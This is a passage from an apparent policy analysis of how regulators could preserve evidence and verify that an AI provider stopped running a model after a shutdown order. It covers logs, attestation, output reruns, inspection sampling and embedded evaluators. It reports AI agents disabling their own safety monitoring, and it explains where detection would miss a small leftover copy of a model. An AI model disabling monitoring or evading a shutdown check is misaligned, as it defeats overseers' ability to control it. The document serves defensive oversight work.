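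At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing 450 terabytes would cost $9,000 a month, which is trivial for any company the AI Kill Switch Act would cover. Reading the records costs far more. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse its transcripts in six days. It had to delegate much of the work to AI agents and was slow to catch some of their errors. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. An investigator should have such a model ready before an incident.

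Ninety days may also be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January, at least 182 days earlier. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for some logs may run out before anyone notices a slow attack. Transcripts of internal tests are a good first choice for longer retention, because they should contain few customer conversations.

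### Risks of keeping the evidence

A serious objection to making extra copies of a dangerous model is that a thief who stole the sealed copy could run it without any safeguards. But preservation can also leave a company with fewer copies than before. OpenAI moved the research model and its close relatives to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It had reported that all work with these models was shut down by July 23, then found another version in use on July 29. Preserving a model safely therefore includes searching for every copy. The company could also split the encryption key with an outside body, so that neither could open the file alone, and destroy the copy on a fixed date unless a judge extends the deadline.

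A model sealed so tightly that investigators cannot run it is little use as evidence. METR could not run the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR therefore could not repeat the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's view of its incidents. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review in which METR could run the relevant models. An order could require similar access on a disconnected machine, with the company's staff present.

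The records also contain private data. An agent's transcript may include a user's emails or, as in July, passwords stolen from a victim. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving the fuller version to investigators who need it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in its report. Both problems justify limiting who sees the evidence, but not destroying it. The company should also quickly tell victims which credentials appear in the records so they can replace them.

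In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Even a provider that preserves every record it has may therefore lack records of some of what its model did.

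## Checking afterwards that a model was stopped

A confirmation can be wrong without anyone lying. Federal agencies marked Cisco devices as "patched" when they were vulnerable, and OpenAI overlooked a version of a model it had reported as shut down. Some of the evidence that would reveal such a mistake exists only if someone starts collecting it before the deadline.

### The claim to test

The inspector needs a claim that a single piece of evidence could disprove: after time T, model M answered no requests except those the order allowed. The order has to define each part of this claim.

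- Time T: the deadline, with a time zone and a rule for unfinished work. An agent that starts a task at 6:50 p.m. could still be working on it at midnight.
- Model M: the weights that the provider must stop using, identified by their hash, and every version made from them. Further training or compression changes the hash, so a list of hashes alone would leave out the model's close relatives.
- Answered: produced any output, whether for a customer, a member of staff, an automated test or another model.
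- Allowed: the exceptions, such as safety tests like those of Fable 5 after the June order. If such work goes through separate accounts, an inspector can tell it apart from forbidden use.

The claim that a model was stopped covers only machines that the provider or its partners control. A provider may obey the order in full while a thief keeps running a stolen copy.

### Why an absence is hard to prove

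To confirm that a model was stopped, an inspector would need a complete list of the places where it could run, a complete record of what happened in each, and a good reason to trust the records. Even a thousand refused requests would not be enough, because the model could be answering somewhere else. A single output from the model after the reported stop time would disprove the claim that it was stopped.

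It is often easier to show what the machines were doing instead. Suppose a provider has 10,000 servers, which gives it 240,000 server-hours a day. If its records assign 239,000 of those to other models, training, repairs and idle time, the inspector has 1,000 left to ask about. A model with one trillion parameters, as in the earlier storage estimate, has two terabytes of weights, so a working copy would need at least four servers with 640 gigabytes of chip memory each. The unexplained hours would be enough to run ten such copies all day.

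### Six kinds of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that depends least on the company.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Does it work weeks later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test requests | Whether and when customers lost access | Staff use and internal jobs | No, the tests must start before the deadline |
| Partner clouds' records | When a partner cut off access, and who used the model there | The provider's own machines | Yes, if the partner kept them |
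| Power and network traffic | Whether a whole site or cluster went quiet | Which model a busy site was running | Yes, if someone was measuring the right equipment |
| On-site inspection | What a machine is running now | Other sites and earlier activity | Only for the day of the visit |
| Chip use | Which chips were busy or had their memory full | Which model was using them | Yes, if the provider saved the readings |
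| Gateway and scheduling logs | Who sent requests, and which programs ran where | Anything the software did not record | Yes, if the provider preserved them |

An agency can open ordinary customer accounts in several regions and send the same short request every few minutes, starting an hour before the deadline. The early answers show that the accounts work, and the first refusal shows when access ended. If the agency starts three weeks later, it learns only that the service is closed by then, although customers' records of error messages may help show when access ended. An answer after the deadline is not always a violation, because another model may have written it. For example, when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, so the agency has to work out which model wrote the reply.

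A partner cloud's records are useful if the partner runs the service itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock. If the provider only rents machines from a cloud company, that company may know how busy the machines were but not which model they were running. Partners also have their own interests. Amazon, for example, earns money from selling access to Claude. The agency must also ask each partner separately to keep its records.

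Power measurements work best when the order leaves machines idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking that a data centre is off by measuring its power draw, accounting for backup generators, and possibly by thermal imaging. If the operator has unplugged only certain servers, cameras or a physical inspection could confirm it. But a provider ordered to stop one model will usually reassign its servers to another, and the power draw will hardly change. A single leftover copy running on four servers would use roughly 40 kilowatts, or 0.04% of the supply of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is too little to detect from the data centre's total power draw.

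Network traffic has a similar weakness. A billion text requests a day, at five kilobytes each, would average less than half a gigabit per second, which a home fibre connection could carry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous on-site measurement of power, heat and network activity at declared chip clusters, but mainly to detect large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks and are much easier to notice than one model answering questions.

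An inspector can choose a server, see which programs are running and compare the hash of the loaded weights with that of the forbidden model. Counting the machines can also reveal some that are missing from the company's list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records and satellite or infrared images to find entire undeclared clusters. It warns that inspections work less well as AI development spreads over many small clusters, but whistleblowers and custody records for chips could still help. These proposals are for treaties between countries, whereas an agency dealing with one company can subpoena invoices and question staff under oath.

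Chips also measure how busy they are and how much of their memory is in use. A loaded model takes up memory even when nobody is sending it requests, so the readings can show that a supposedly empty machine still has something loaded. To identify the model, the inspector needs logs from the gateway and from the scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines. These records are the most detailed evidence available weeks later, but the company's own systems produced all of them.

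### Logs that reveal changes

A tamper-evident log lets an inspector detect later changes to its entries. Each time the provider's software writes an entry, it computes a hash from that entry and the previous hash, so altering the entry for 7:05 p.m. would change every hash from then on. The provider could still hide a change by recomputing the whole chain, so the software sends the newest hash to the agency every minute. A day's hashes would take up about 46 kilobytes and reveal nothing about customers. Weeks later, the inspector recomputes the chain from the stored log and compares the results with the hashes the agency received.

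The provider can also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash combines two from the level below. It can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries by revealing about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte in all, while keeping the other entries private. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to detect improperly issued website certificates.

The method is well established and takes few resources, but it has to be running before the order arrives, because a chain that starts afterwards could begin with altered entries. It cannot reveal requests that the software never recorded. The inspector has to look for those by comparing the log with other evidence, such as chip use or a partner's records.

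### Reports signed by chips

Attestation gives the inspector a report generated by a chip in the company's machine rather than written by its staff. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the chip, and when the machine starts, the chip stores hashes of the software that the machine loads. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The number proves that the report is new, and the signature proves that it came from a genuine chip. The inspector compares the hashes with those of approved software.

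Since its H100 generation, Nvidia has sold AI chips that can produce reports on their own firmware and settings, but these reports don't cover the weights. For an inspector to learn which model is loaded, the server must also run approved software that hashes the weights as it loads them. A provider would have to install this software on every server in advance. The inspector would also need a report from every server, because any server left unchecked could still be running the model.

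Using attestation across a provider's entire fleet to verify a shutdown is still a proposal, as are chips with operating licences, which would need permission to keep working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that manufacturers would probably have to harden such chips during production, and that a mechanism able to resist determined adversaries may be hard to design.

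### Finding out which model wrote an answer

If a provider claims that an older model wrote every answer after 7 p.m., an inspector can try to regenerate a random sample of the stored answers on a trusted copy of that model. If the claim is true, the copy should pick nearly all the same tokens when it uses the same random seed. An answer from the forbidden model would usually differ from the copy's within a few words.

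Rounding in the chips can still change a few of the tokens the model picks. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Forcing the chip to add numbers in a fixed order would prevent such differences but slow it down. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes letting the model write at normal speed, checking the tokens with a more consistent calculation, and going back to correct any that differ. If providers adopted such a system, an inspector could expect an exact match.

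A test can also tolerate the rounding. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compared a model's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy using the same seed. Within 300 tokens, they could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself with an AUC above 0.999. Given one altered output and one correct output picked at random, the test would rank the altered one as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. Two entirely different models should be even easier to distinguish. The method requires nothing extra from the provider, but the inspector needs enough chips to run the model.

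The rate of false alarms depends on how suspicious an answer must look before the inspector flags it, so the AUC alone does not give that rate. Even a rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alarms in a million answers. One flagged answer is therefore a reason to investigate, while a group of them from the same hour and cluster would be strong evidence of a violation.

The inspector also has to reproduce the provider's software closely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which developed a similar check to detect theft of a model's weights, notes that some programs skip the random draw when only one possible token remains. If the inspector's software makes the draw anyway, the two programs will use different random numbers from then on, and later tokens may differ even though the model is the same. A provider should therefore preserve its sampling code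 and seeds along with the weights.

Under a third approach, the inspector would not need the weights. In November 2026 Anthropic and several academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof of which model wrote a given answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that commits it to specific weights without revealing them, and then supplies a proof with each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

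*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary 24-thread processor can check it in 17 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

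Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. No provider could do this for all its traffic, but proving a sample is practical. At the published speeds, one chip could prove 1,000 such requests in about 2.6 hours, and an inspector could check them in under five hours. The prototype still needs scrutiny because, Pogorelec reports, its developers do not promise that the paper, the computer-checked mathematics and the running code all describe the same system.

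Reruns and proofs can check only answers that the inspector already has. They are most useful for checking the provider's account of what its machines did after the deadline. Both depend on stored prompts and outputs, which some customers' contracts bar the provider from keeping.

### How many servers to check

An inspector is unlikely to visit every server, so an agency would probably check a random sample. If 1% of the servers are still running the model, each check has a 99% chance of missing it, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 299 checks, that probability is about 5%. The number of checks needed to reach 5% is almost the same for a fleet of 10,000 servers as for one of 100,000.

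A clean result means that if 1% of the servers had been running the model, the inspector would very probably have found at least one. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the model is off. A model running on fewer servers is much easier to miss, as the table shows for a fleet of 10,000.

| Servers still running the model | Chance that 299 checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
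| 4 (one working copy) | 89% |
| 1 | 97% |

The inspector would have to sample more than half the fleet to have a 95% chance of finding a single working copy running on four servers. Sampling is a good way to discover that the provider forgot a whole region, but finding one leftover copy requires software to compare the scheduling logs and chip readings of every machine.

The calculation also assumes that the list of servers is complete. Suppose the provider has 10,500 servers but lists only 10,000, and the model is running on the other 500. The inspector could check every server on the list and find nothing, even though nearly 5% of the provider's servers are violating the order. The inspector would also miss a copy running on a contractor's machines or a partner's cloud if those weren't listed. The agency should therefore compare the list with purchase records, cloud invoices and a physical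 count before sampling from it.

If each check recognises a running model only 80% of the time, the chance of missing all the offending servers rises from 5% to about 9%. The agency has to pick the servers itself, at random and without notice. An inspection on July 1 shows only what the servers were doing that day. To learn about the three weeks before, the inspector has to sample hours from trustworthy logs.

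### Who should do the checking

An agency's own staff can demand access and do not depend on the company for money, but few officials know how a particular provider's clusters work, and learning takes time. Contractors can supply auditors quickly, though a consulting firm may also sell services to the AI company or hope to. Since October 2026, the embedded evaluators who already work inside AI companies have been another option.

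Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have prevented incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which began earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to carry out embedded evaluations. But the argument is sound, and embedded evaluators' knowledge of a company's systems would also help to check a shutdown.

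Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment at the company, and about as much access to its tools as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to redact sensitive information in categories set out in advance, but it decides for itself whether a passage falls into one of those categories. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

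OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and describes assessments involving four organisations. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
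| Goodfire | Problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, past transcripts and selected tests |

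These are pilots with fixed subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve its staff and any further access it requests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

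Verifying a shutdown is not among the subjects in the table, and some of the terms would hinder it. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who remembers a copy of the model that others have forgotten may be an inspector's best witness, and should be able to speak to the agency without the company's permission.

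### Redactions and secrecy

OpenAI can ask all four organisations to redact confidential information and to delay publication. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. But Transluce may not publish anything about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was of this kind. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms do not mention sending it to a government.

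METR's work at Anthropic provides the first evidence of how redaction works in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a light review based on one internal document. Anthropic had a right of veto and could redact anything, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

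Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. This would be a serious problem for a shutdown check if the agency, like the public, could not see the evidence. Anthropic gives information about its computing resources as an example of what it cannot share publicly, and an inspector needs that information to complete a list of servers. A sensible rule would let the agency see everything and let the company request redactions only from the public version. That version should still state how many machines the inspectors checked, how they chose them and which places they could not examine.

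### Independence

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit the company, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

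The social ties matter, but METR's readiness to disclose the redactions counts in its favour. Revocable access is the more serious weakness for an emergency order. A company fighting an order has a motive to withdraw the evaluators' access. Evaluators also have a motive to be lenient if they want to be invited back. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites another American precedent, the rule that meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

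Inspectors need to understand the software around a model as well as the model itself. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point about tests of AI agents and added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Both concerns apply to checking a shutdown. An inspector who understands language models but not scheduling software could miss a running copy, and two inspectors who define "stopped" differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

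An agency could combine these groups. Its own officials would lead the check, since they have the legal power to demand records and enter buildings. Embedded evaluators would explain the company's systems and help test the server list, and technicians with no ties to the company would choose and examine the sample. The law should guarantee the evaluators' access until the check is over and let them report directly to the agency, which should pay for the work. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
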